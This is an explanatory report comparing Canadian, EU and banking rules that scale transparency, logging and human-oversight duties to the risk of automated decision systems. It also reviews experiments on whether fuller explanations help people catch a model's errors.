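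The published explanation is fairly detailed even at Level I. It has to cover the system's role in the decision, the input data and their sources, the criteria the system applies to them, the output, the principal factors behind a decision, and the results of any reviews or audits. The individual explanation adds the reason for the decision, the main factors that led to the system's output, and how officers used that output. The draft gives the scoring or the weights of certain factors as examples of what this explanation could include.

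If the invented lender were a federal department with a Level II system, it might tell the applicant in its letter that each missed payment takes 30 points off the score, and that the operator saw the score of 80 and did not change it. A lender that gives principal reasons under US credit law does not have to disclose either fact.

Most record-keeping duties don't vary with the level. Under the draft, every department has to keep all released versions of the software and document the system's decisions and assessments. It also has to record complaints, unexpected effects and each time staff overrode the system. This makes sense because a department has to decide what to record before it knows which cases will matter.

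The draft dropped one form of disclosure, the duty to release the source code of systems the government owns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that the government no longer had to release any of its other source code. Few refused applicants will need the code, but an outside expert who wants to test a system may.

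### A study permit extension

Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes a system for foreign students who want to extend their study permits. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, published its assessment of the system in November 2025. The software is a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. It can find an applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers assess the eligibility of anyone the software doesn't approve. They also check every applicant for criminal and security problems and make every final decision.

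The system scored 58 points for risk and 69 for mitigation. Since 69 is about 90% of the maximum of 77, IRCC could deduct 15% from the risk score, which lowers it to 49.3. That is 29% of 169, so the system is in Level II. It would have been in Level II without the deduction too, at 34%. The published level confirms that the deduction is 15% of the score, because deducting 15 percentage points would have left 19% and put the system in Level I.

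Under the draft's Level II duties, IRCC must announce the system on every channel through which students apply, publish a description of how it works, and give every student it refuses an individual explanation. At least one expert must review the system, IRCC must analyse its effects on different groups, and an assistant deputy minister must approve it. IRCC also leaves the final decision to officers, which Level II does not require.

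Applicants can read about a similar tool in IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, which says that the software picks out routine applications and can find people eligible using criteria that officers developed. It adds that an officer may still approve an application that the software did not. This is enough to reassure someone whose application takes longer than a friend's, but it doesn't explain what made the application unusual.

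The experts who review the study permit system come from another federal department, which the rules allow. IRCC also chose Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, to review an earlier model, and summarises that review in its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. Reviewers from other departments understand how government decisions work, but they may be reluctant to embarrass a department that could one day review them.

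Unusually, IRCC also withholds the system's rules and analysis from its own officers so that they won't simply follow the system. An officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can still infer that the system didn't approve that applicant. The individual explanation must describe how the system reached its output, which the officer who refused the student doesn't know, so somebody else at IRCC has to supply that part of the letter.

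According to the Open Government Portal, IRCC modified its record of the assessment on 31 March 2026, so the figures here come from the original release.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses risk classes instead of a score. Numeum's *Guide de mise en oeuvre de l'AI Act* (2025), written for French companies, reduces the Act to three steps: finding the system's risk class, finding the company's role in supplying or using it, and looking up the resulting duties. The two main roles are the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For systems that make decisions about people, the important class is "high-risk", which mostly means the uses listed in Annex III, such as judging creditworthiness.

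| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation, complete before the system goes on the market and up to date afterwards |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically; storage of the logs under the provider's control |
| Article 13 | Provider | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly |
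| Article 14 | Mainly the provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Trained staff with authority to oversee the system, monitoring, storage of logs, and notice to the people affected |

The technical documentation is close to the system file in the six levels of detail for the invented refusal. Under Annex IV, it must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, the training data and where they came from, and the tests, with dated and signed reports. It must also cover how accurate the system is for the particular groups it will be used on. Such a file would record why the invented lender gives points for years at an address, but it is meant for the authorities, and the applicant has no right to it.

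The instructions under Article 13 are shorter and are written for the deployer. They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, the input data it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where relevant, they must also give its performance for specific groups. An operator would find much of what she needs there if her employer passes it on.

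Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output or stop the system. They should also know that people tend to rely too much on such systems. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider of a system that approves mortgages may therefore have to do more than the provider of one that approves small phone contracts, but the Act does not specify how much more.

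### What a log has to contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor how the system works. The level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but for most high-risk systems the article does not list the fields to be logged.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a database. For these systems a log must contain at least:

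- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item relates to Article 14, which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt from this requirement.

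Even this short minimum would be very useful to an investigator. If the system matched the wrong person, the log would show which image caused the match and who confirmed it. Article 12 doesn't guarantee as much information for the invented loan refusal. The lender could argue that a log of the time, the score and any technical faults is enough to monitor the system. A regulator could reply that nobody can monitor a credit model without records of its inputs and the operators' overrides. The regulator has the better argument, but the text allows either reading.

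Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Someone who discovers after eight months that they were refused a loan because of a stranger's missed payment may therefore find that the technical documentation still exists but the log of their case doesn't. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, which may help the applicant.

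### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the kind of system, according to an EU document published by the French Sénat. The AI Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

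One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so standards could specify what to log. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was also in draft. Engineers can use drafts as guidance, but a provider gets the presumption only by following a final standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

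It was also unclear which systems counted as high-risk. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU noted that the Commission was still working on its guidelines for classifying systems.

A list can miss systems that a questionnaire would cover. No entry in Annex III mentions child protection. A social services department might argue that the list doesn't cover software for deciding which children to refer to a court, because the software doesn't assess anyone's eligibility for a public service. A Canadian federal department couldn't make that argument, because it must complete the assessment for every system that supports an administrative decision. The list's advantage is that a department can't lower a system's class by understating the risks in its answers.

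### Model tiers in banking

In 2011, well before the AI Act, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to match the rigour of each model's validation to its complexity and materiality, meaning how much depends on the model. It set no fixed tiers. A bank should check for later revisions before relying on the 2011 wording.

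SR 11-7 also called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, what it assumes and where its limits are. This standard is more useful than a list of headings because a bank can test it. The invented lender could give its file on the points table to an analyst from another team and see whether she can explain why an applicant with a score of 80 failed without calling the designer.

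British guidance does require banks to sort their models into tiers. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Each bank assigns its models to tiers by materiality and complexity, and uses the tiers to decide which models need the most thorough validation and the tightest controls. For complex models, a bank can take into account how hard they are to explain.

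These tiers mainly protect the bank. Suppose the invented lender uses the points table for £200 million of ordinary loans and a second model for £2 million of emergency loans of £200 each. Ranking by money would put the points table in the top tier and the second model in the bottom one, even though the second model determines whether 10,000 people can repair a boiler or pay the rent. The bank could count lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which would indirectly take account of its customers' interests, but it doesn't bear most of the losses that a wrongly refused borrower suffers.

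### Who decides how high the stakes are?

In Canada, the department that wants to use a system also scores it. Its staff know the system best, but they have an incentive to score it low, because a lower score means less work and an easier approval. The questionnaire's instructions make this problem worse, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but it also means a department can get a lower score by not knowing about a risk.

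Suppose a system would score 88 points, or 52%, if the department knew how long the harm from a mistake lasts, and the true answer is worth four points more than the lowest option. A department that hasn't found out gets the lowest score for that question, which brings the total to 84 points, just under 50%. The system drops from Level III to Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. Assigning the highest score to an unknown risk would give departments a reason to investigate.

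The deduction for mitigation has a similar effect. A system with 48 points for risk scores 28%, which puts it in Level II. It stays there if the department earns 61 points for mitigation, just short of the 80% mark. With 62 points, the department can deduct 15% from the risk score, which leaves 40.8 points, or 24%, and moves the system to Level I. One extra point for consulting someone would mean that the directive no longer guarantees refused applicants an individual explanation or requires an expert to review the system.

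Good safeguards reduce risk, so it is reasonable to give departments credit for them. A department with an audit trail and a working appeals process will probably correct more of its mistakes. But an appeals process is much less useful to people who don't know why they were refused. It would be safer to let safeguards ease the approval process without reducing the duty to explain decisions.

The EU also leaves much to self-assessment. A provider can treat a system on the list as outside the high-risk class if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that assessment, and it can't use the exemption if the system profiles people, so most credit scoring would not qualify.

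Banks have the better arrangement, because the British guidance requires an informed reviewer to examine critically, at regular intervals, whether each model is in the right tier, and the supervisor can ask to see the reasoning. Canada's peer reviewers could do the same job, and the November 2024 draft already adds the impact assessment to the material they examine. But they would not see a system wrongly scored as Level I, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only at the other three levels.

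### One level for decisions of different gravity

All three designs classify the system rather than the individual decision. IRCC's assessment treats the effects of a refused study permit extension as reversible, because the student has 90 days to apply again or can go to the Federal Court. That is fair for many students, but the average processing time before the launch was 162 days, so a second application could mean waiting five more months. A student in the last term of a degree could lose far more from that delay than one who has yet to choose a course, but both get the same Level II protection.

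The AI Act's single high-risk class has the same weakness on a larger scale. The same system, with the same documentation and log, can produce a credit score that stops someone from getting a €10 phone contract and one that stops a family from getting a mortgage.

IRCC could ask students about the consequences of a refusal, as the city could ask drivers about their fines. If students stated on the form that a refusal would end their degree, IRCC could assign a second officer and a fuller file to those cases. The Canadian levels and the European class both set minimums, so they allow this but give an organisation no reason to do it.

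### More procedures, the same explanation

Canada's table becomes stricter with each level, but the person affected sees little of the difference. The duty to explain a refusal is the same from Level II to Level IV, so someone facing an irreversible decision is owed the same explanation as someone who can reapply next month. The stricter requirements are for a human decision-maker, further training, a second expert and approval by more senior people.

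This can be defended because the individual explanation is already quite full at Level II, and a longer letter might not help. A person in a Level IV case may instead need confidence that someone competent checked the system, which the peer reviews can provide. Canadian courts also separately require more thorough reasons where the consequences are severe, as in Mason v. Canada, and the directive leaves that requirement in place.

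The defence is weaker for errors in one person's data. Neither two expert reviewers nor a committee of ministers would notice that a missed payment in someone's file belongs to another person. A human decision-maker might, but only if the file shows where the payment came from. At Level III and above, the directive could easily require the department to send people the data it holds about them, with the source of each item, before it makes the decision final.

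Officials knew that explanation was a difficulty. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies on an earlier review, covers it among the directive's challenges and risks. The later draft responded by specifying what an explanation must include, but it did not give people at the upper levels anything more.

The AI Act also adds procedures, though it distinguishes better between readers. Authorities get the technical documentation, deployers get instructions, and affected people get notice and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation under Article 86. But the amount of detail each group receives doesn't increase with the harm a particular decision can do.

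### Do departments comply?

Canada's fourth review of its directive, in 2024, set out to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. The Secretariat had to propose such reports after five years, which suggests that it had no regular way of knowing who was complying. The summaries will help, but departments that score their own systems will also be certifying their own compliance.

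Published assessments let outsiders make some checks. For example, the Government of Canada assessed two tools that help staff prioritise employment insurance claims. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one gives a score of 27 and Level II. Puzzlingly, its assessment of the other gives a higher score of 30 but only Level I, with no notice or peer review.

A score of 30 falls within the lowest 25% only if the maximum is about 120 or more. A score of 27 exceeds 25% only if the maximum is below 108. Unless one of the results is a mistake, the two scores must come from versions of the questionnaire with different maximums. This is plausible because *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the government has revised the questions and scoring over the years. A reader can't compare the levels of two systems without knowing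 which version produced each level.

The lack of a standard may also explain some poor compliance. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive said its requirements differed because the systems could do different types of harm. The people who had to implement the requirements wanted to know what standard they had to meet, the witness said, but nobody had developed one. A department can know that it owes a "meaningful explanation" without knowing whether half a page is enough.

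### The case for fixed tiers

Supporters of fixed tiers can use that testimony to argue that officials who struggled even with a table of duties would struggle more with a bare instruction to be proportionate. Under a fixed tier, a department knows before it builds anything that it will need an expert review and a human decision-maker, so it can budget for both. Outsiders can also check compliance more easily, since anyone can see whether a peer review exists, but it is hard to prove that an organisation's oversight was less "robust" than its risks required.

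Sharp thresholds are also partly unavoidable, because a rule has to draw a line somewhere between systems that leave the final decision to a human and those that don't. Wherever that line is, two systems one point apart will have different duties.

This answer works less well for duties that come in degrees, such as how long to keep a log, how many cases to audit or how much of the file to show an applicant, than for duties that an organisation either fulfils or doesn't. Canada could, for example, require a department to audit a share of its decisions that rises steadily with the risk score, and keep the four levels for approval and human involvement. A one-point difference in the score would then change the audit by a few cases instead of removing a safeguard.

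## Does more detail help people catch wrong decisions?

Knowing more about how a system reached its result helps people notice mistakes when the extra detail makes the result easier to check than to work out from scratch. Otherwise it often makes no difference, and in some experiments people who saw how a model worked were worse at correcting its mistakes. Rules that require fuller explanations or a human decision-maker are based on the assumption that people notice more mistakes when they know more, which experiments only partly support.

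Many studies measure whether people trust a system, how well they understand it or which explanation they prefer, rather than whether they catch its errors. None of these is a reliable substitute for measuring error detection. Suppose the invented lender starts showing an operator the contributions of +120, −60 and +20 as well as the score of 80. She may trust the score more because she can see the arithmetic, understand the points table well enough to predict the next score, and prefer the new screen to the old one, but she could still refuse the loan because of a missed payment that was someone else's.

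### Trust in a grade

A dispute over homework grades prompted an early experiment on how much to explain. Students in a large university class were upset that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor released both the original and adjusted grades. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) recreated the situation in an online course where students marked one another's essays and software adjusted the marks for harsh or unreliable markers.

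Each of the 103 students in the analysis saw their grade with one of three amounts of information. They then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The table splits the students into two groups: those whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves, and everyone else.

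| What the student saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the peers' original grades and how the software adjusted them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation seems to have reassured disappointed students, but seeing the original grades seems to have undone the effect. Among the other students, trust didn't clearly depend on the level of detail.

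The evidence for this pattern is thin. The table splits 103 people into six groups. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and satisfied students at each level of detail, but not the drop from 3.72 to 2.77. The explanation also told students that the software corrected for bias, so they may have responded to that reassurance rather than to the amount of information.

Kizilcec also didn't examine whether the students were right to trust their grades. A student who finds that three peers gave the same essay very different marks has good reason to trust the grade less. A loan applicant who finds a stranger's missed payment in their file will also trust the lender less, and that is a good reason to show them the file.

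### Understanding a recommendation

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished between how sound and how complete an explanation is. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. If the invented lender's letter mentions only missed payments, it is sound but incomplete. A simple rule that usually gives the same answer as a model with hundreds of inputs is a less sound explanation of that model.

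The researchers gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs from a music recommender, with printed sheets explaining each choice. Each person got one of four versions of the sheets: sound and complete, sound but incomplete, complete but simplified, or medium on both counts. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had picked it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

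In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. People with the sound but incomplete version also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best.

Simplifying the explanations reduced trust. The three people who trusted their explanations least all had the simplified version, which mentioned only one characteristic of each song. One of them couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness, when it also used several other characteristics. People with the fullest version trusted their explanations most.

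The study tested each version on only four or five people. It shows that a full explanation does not always overwhelm readers, but it is too small to show how often one helps them. Participants could also study the sheets in sessions of up to two hours, whereas an operator may have three minutes.

Even the fullest explanations didn't stop participants from assuming that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Every participant made this mistake at some point, although one of the sheets listed everything the recommender used. An operator could similarly assume that the score of 80 already takes the hospital letter into account.

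### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether people catch a model's errors, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

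In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The main test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced bathrooms without regard to the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula didn't significantly change how closely people followed the model.

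In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the mistake than those who did not. This suggests that operators should form their own view before they see a score, but the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. Forming a view first is also slow, and the people who re-marked every answer in Faas and colleagues' study found doing so frustrating.

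In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't, as before. The warning helped people correct the model, and with it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

The invented operator is in a similar position to the participants, because the points table adds up correctly but ignores illness, just as the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. A note on her screen that the file contains a letter would probably help her more than the table. But software can only flag things that somebody thought to check for, such as an attached letter or a payment that it matched by name alone.

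### Data scientists and their tools

The apartment experiments used members of the public, and experts might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on US census data from 1994. Six used a type of model that shows the effect of each input as a graph. The other five used SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution to a result. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. They also asked the participants whether the model would still work on current data and how to improve it.

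| Problem | Data scientists who identified it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Two inputs contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands replaced exact working hours | 3 |
| A model based on 1994 data might not suit current data | 10 |
| Ways to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

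The data scientists had 44 chances to find a planted fault and found it 11 times. They did much better on the last two problems, where the researchers' questions drew their attention to the issue, much as the warning did for the unusual apartment.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Many were inclined to put a model into use despite noticing something suspicious, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants were less often inclined to do so.

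The exercise shows that an expert can have detailed information about a faulty model and still miss the fault. So the invented lender shouldn't assume that its data scientist would find a problem with name matching just because she has access to the whole system file. The exercise doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults, because everyone in it used a tool.

### "Why this instead of that?"

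An explanation can be shorter without simplifying the system if it answers a narrower question. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a system did one thing instead of another, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have changed the result. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a way to produce contrastive explanations for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences.

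In Winikoff's example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. It can get coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, get it from Ann's office if she is there, or buy it from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, but only two of them also answer "why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?"

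| Part of the full explanation | Does it explain the choice between the cards? |
|---|---|
| The goal was to get coffee from the kitchen | No, because either card would do |
| A staff card was available | No, because this is true of either option |
| Ann was not in her office | No, because this only rules out her coffee |
| The agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee | No, because this only rules out the shop |
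| Its own card was available | Yes |
| The agent ranks using its own card above using a colleague's | Yes |

A contrastive explanation includes only the differences between two options. Winikoff tested this method on 1,000 randomly generated plans. As full explanations grew beyond ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

Winikoff then used online volunteers to compare full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The final analysis included 104 volunteers, who read about six situations involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They favoured the contrastive explanation in two situations, the full one in two others, and neither in the remaining two.

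People who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than people who received full explanations. Typical trust scores out of 5 were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, though another passage in the paper swaps the 3.0 and the 3.17. People who received contrastive explanations also said they understood the system better, but only in one of the six situations.

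In two situations, people with a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people with no explanation. The paper's own test found no significant difference in trust between full explanations and none, although Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced it. The volunteers didn't have to find any mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations help people find them.

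A contrastive explanation could even hide a mistake. Suppose the invented applicant passed last year with no missed payments and three years at the address, scoring 120 − 0 + 15 = 135, and asks why they failed this time. A contrastive answer would mention the two missed payments and the extra year at the address, but not income, because the lender recorded it as £30,000 both times. If the applicant earned £40,000 in both years, the omitted income figure was the only incorrect input, and this year's score should have been 160 − 60 + 20 = 120, enough for the loan.

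The comparison also has to be one that interests the reader. In one situation, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to throw the pancake. Winikoff suggests letting users choose the comparison. If operators at the invented lender could do this, they should also have the full list of inputs, in case the error is in something both options share.

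### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. If checking the AI's answer takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept it unchecked. In an earlier experiment, for example, the explanation for an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal was a list of ingredients, but estimating the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the total.

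In experiments where people solved mazes with a simulated AI, researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. In a separate study with 114 people, paying more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

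These results help explain why more detail only sometimes helps. Suppose the invented lender shows the account holder's name and date of birth next to each missed payment. This adds detail to the operator's screen, but it lets her spot a stranger's debt in seconds. If she has to search a long case file for the same facts, she may well accept the score. The full points table would make the screen longer without helping her check whose payment it was.

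### What happens when the stakes rise

If people read more carefully when more depends on the decision, a long file would be less of a problem for a care referral than for a parking fine. The maze study with higher pay supports this, but Johnson (2025) found the opposite in *Raising the Stakes*. In the experiment, 52 online volunteers looked at X-rays of virtual creatures and diagnosed an invented disease, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the accuracy bonus was £1.50; for the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target.

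With the AI's help, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate overall. The high-stakes group made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, the typical participant kept that answer 33% of the time under high stakes and 42% under low stakes, although this difference was just short of statistical significance.

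The AI was right in 70% of cases, and the high-stakes group had been told they would get nothing if they scored below 75%, so deferring to the AI was a poor way to earn the larger bonus. Extra time helped the low-stakes group keep correct answers, but Johnson's estimates imply that this benefit roughly disappeared under high stakes. That is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

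The experiment may not have changed how much participants cared, since both groups typically gave the task the highest possible rating for importance. The high-stakes group also had a harder target and an on-screen warning, either of which could have made them less confident.

The two studies' results may differ because people can verify a path through a maze, whereas Johnson's participants couldn't be sure of a diagnosis however long they looked. Johnson suggests that this uncertainty, combined with pressure, led people to defer to the AI. If that is right, high stakes make people try harder, but the effort only helps when they have something to check the advice against. A social worker who sees a child's risk score without the reports behind it could study the case for an hour and still have no good reason to disagree with the score.

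### Attention, reassurance and disappointment

Limited attention is the best-supported reason why more detail can backfire. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard theory of information overload, in which people make worse decisions when they get more information than they can process. This theory fits the apartment experiments, where a warning about the unusual feature removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. But the warning also gave people a reason to suspect the model was wrong, so it would probably have helped even if attention wasn't the problem.

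The music study is evidence against a simple version of this theory, because the people with the most information understood the system best. But attention still played a part, since people with the more detailed sheets about each song looked at the overview of the system only about half as often as people with the simplified sheets. The hypothetical lender should therefore consider how long an operator has for each application before deciding how much to show her.

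A detailed explanation may also falsely reassure people by leading them to assume that the system must be sound. The data scientists who accepted nonsensical explanations are the clearest example. The apartment experiments offer less support. In the first, people who saw the two-fact formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. In the second, this difference was not significant, yet people who saw the formula were still worse at correcting the mistake. Winikoff's full explanations, however, made some people more doubtful.

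People are poor judges of whether an explanation has reassured them too much. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with designs that forced people to think before relying on the AI, for instance by delaying its explanation. These designs reduced overreliance, but people also rejected correct advice more often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In surveys such as the one by Smith and colleagues, people may therefore prefer explanations that don't help them find errors.

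Whether a decision matches expectations matters more for affected people than for operators. In Kizilcec's experiment, the amount of detail affected trust only among students whose grades disappointed them. Most applicants who read a refusal letter are disappointed too, so unlike operators, they have a reason to study the details. But the experiment measured only trust, and the students who lost it could have been the ones who had found something wrong.

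### From online volunteers to caseworkers

Most of these participants were volunteers who worked on a short, unfamiliar task and would never meet anyone affected by their answers. A caseworker knows the field, may have to defend the decision later and can often ask for more information. She also has a queue of other cases and perhaps a manager who discourages overrides. Some of these differences should make her better than a volunteer at catching errors, and others worse, so the size of an effect in an experiment is weak evidence of its size in her office.

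Errors were also unusually common in some of the experiments. The AI in Johnson's experiment was wrong in 30% of cases, whereas the invented social services department gets 5% of its referrals wrong. A caseworker who sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one has more reason to trust the next one and may check it less carefully. She also rarely learns which of her decisions were wrong.

Experience probably helps but doesn't remove the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the diagnostic error rate in medicine at 10% to 15% and attribute three quarters of the errors to cognitive factors such as biases. A meta-analysis that Johnson cites found that people working with AI often perform worse than people or AI alone.

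Figliè and colleagues tested 134 industrial decision-makers, who answered questions about factory data using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and tables. The chatbot made the work feel easier and sped up the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Answers were not consistently more accurate with either format. For professionals too, easier access to information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. But the experiment compared formats rather than amounts of information, and its findings may not apply to decisions such as whether a family gets a benefit.

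The results are least useful for judges and auditors. A judge hears from opposing sides, who have reason to point out each other's omissions, and usually has far more than a few minutes. An auditor looks for patterns across many cases, which none of these experiments required. The data scientists' task was the closest to an auditor's, and their results suggest that an auditor should start with specific questions, such as whether the same employer appears under several names.

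None of the experiments tested whether people find errors in decisions about themselves. Evidence that detail overwhelms operators is therefore a weak reason to withhold it from applicants.

A lender can test which screen works better for its own staff by planting 100 errors, such as strangers' missed payments, in copies of old applications and having operators review half of them on a full screen and half on a short one. If they found 20 of 50 errors on the full screen and 30 of 50 on the short one, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the lender could barely distinguish it from chance. With 200 errors on each screen, the margin would fall to about 10 points. Operators who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the lender should mix the planted files into their ordinary work and remove them before any letters go out.

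## What makes a detailed record usable?

Suppose the refused applicant sues, and the invented lender hands over 40,000 pages containing every version of the points table, a month of logs and years of emails about the scoring system. One page shows that the software matched a missed payment to the applicant by name alone. At two minutes a page, the applicant's lawyer would need more than 1,300 hours to read everything, and so may never find the mistake the lender has disclosed.

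Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) argue in *Managing Opacity* that, beyond some point, making more information visible leaves outsiders less able to follow how an organisation reached a decision. They call this the transparency paradox. It can happen through neglect, when important facts get lost among everything else the organisation releases (inadvertent opacity). It can also be deliberate, when an organisation that has to disclose something embarrassing releases so much alongside it that readers run out of time before they reach it (strategic opacity).

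The paradox is a theoretical claim. Stohl and colleagues draw a curve on which transparency rises and then falls as visibility increases, but they don't measure it or say how much information is too much. The turning point probably differs between readers and tasks, since the people who got the fullest explanations of a music recommender understood it best.

Their account of what makes information accessible is more useful to someone designing a record. Readers have to know that the information exists and who holds it, understand how the organisation has sorted it, and have the skill to extract and interpret it. Doing all this also mustn't take too much effort. The applicant's lawyer would need to know that the software logs how it matches payments, find that log among the others, and know that "match type 2" means only the name matched, and nothing else.

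Stohl and colleagues give an example of bad sorting from the library of the London School of Economics, which had three catalogues in the early 1970s. Two used standard headings such as author, title and subject, while the third listed books in order of arrival. Anyone looking for a book in the third had to read through the titles one by one. A log is usually in the same order, because software adds each entry as the event happens.

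The effort it takes to check a record can by itself determine whether anybody does. For many years, people who wanted to know what American public universities paid their staff had to travel to the state capital and read through a binder. The salaries were as public then as after they went online, but far fewer people could realistically check them.

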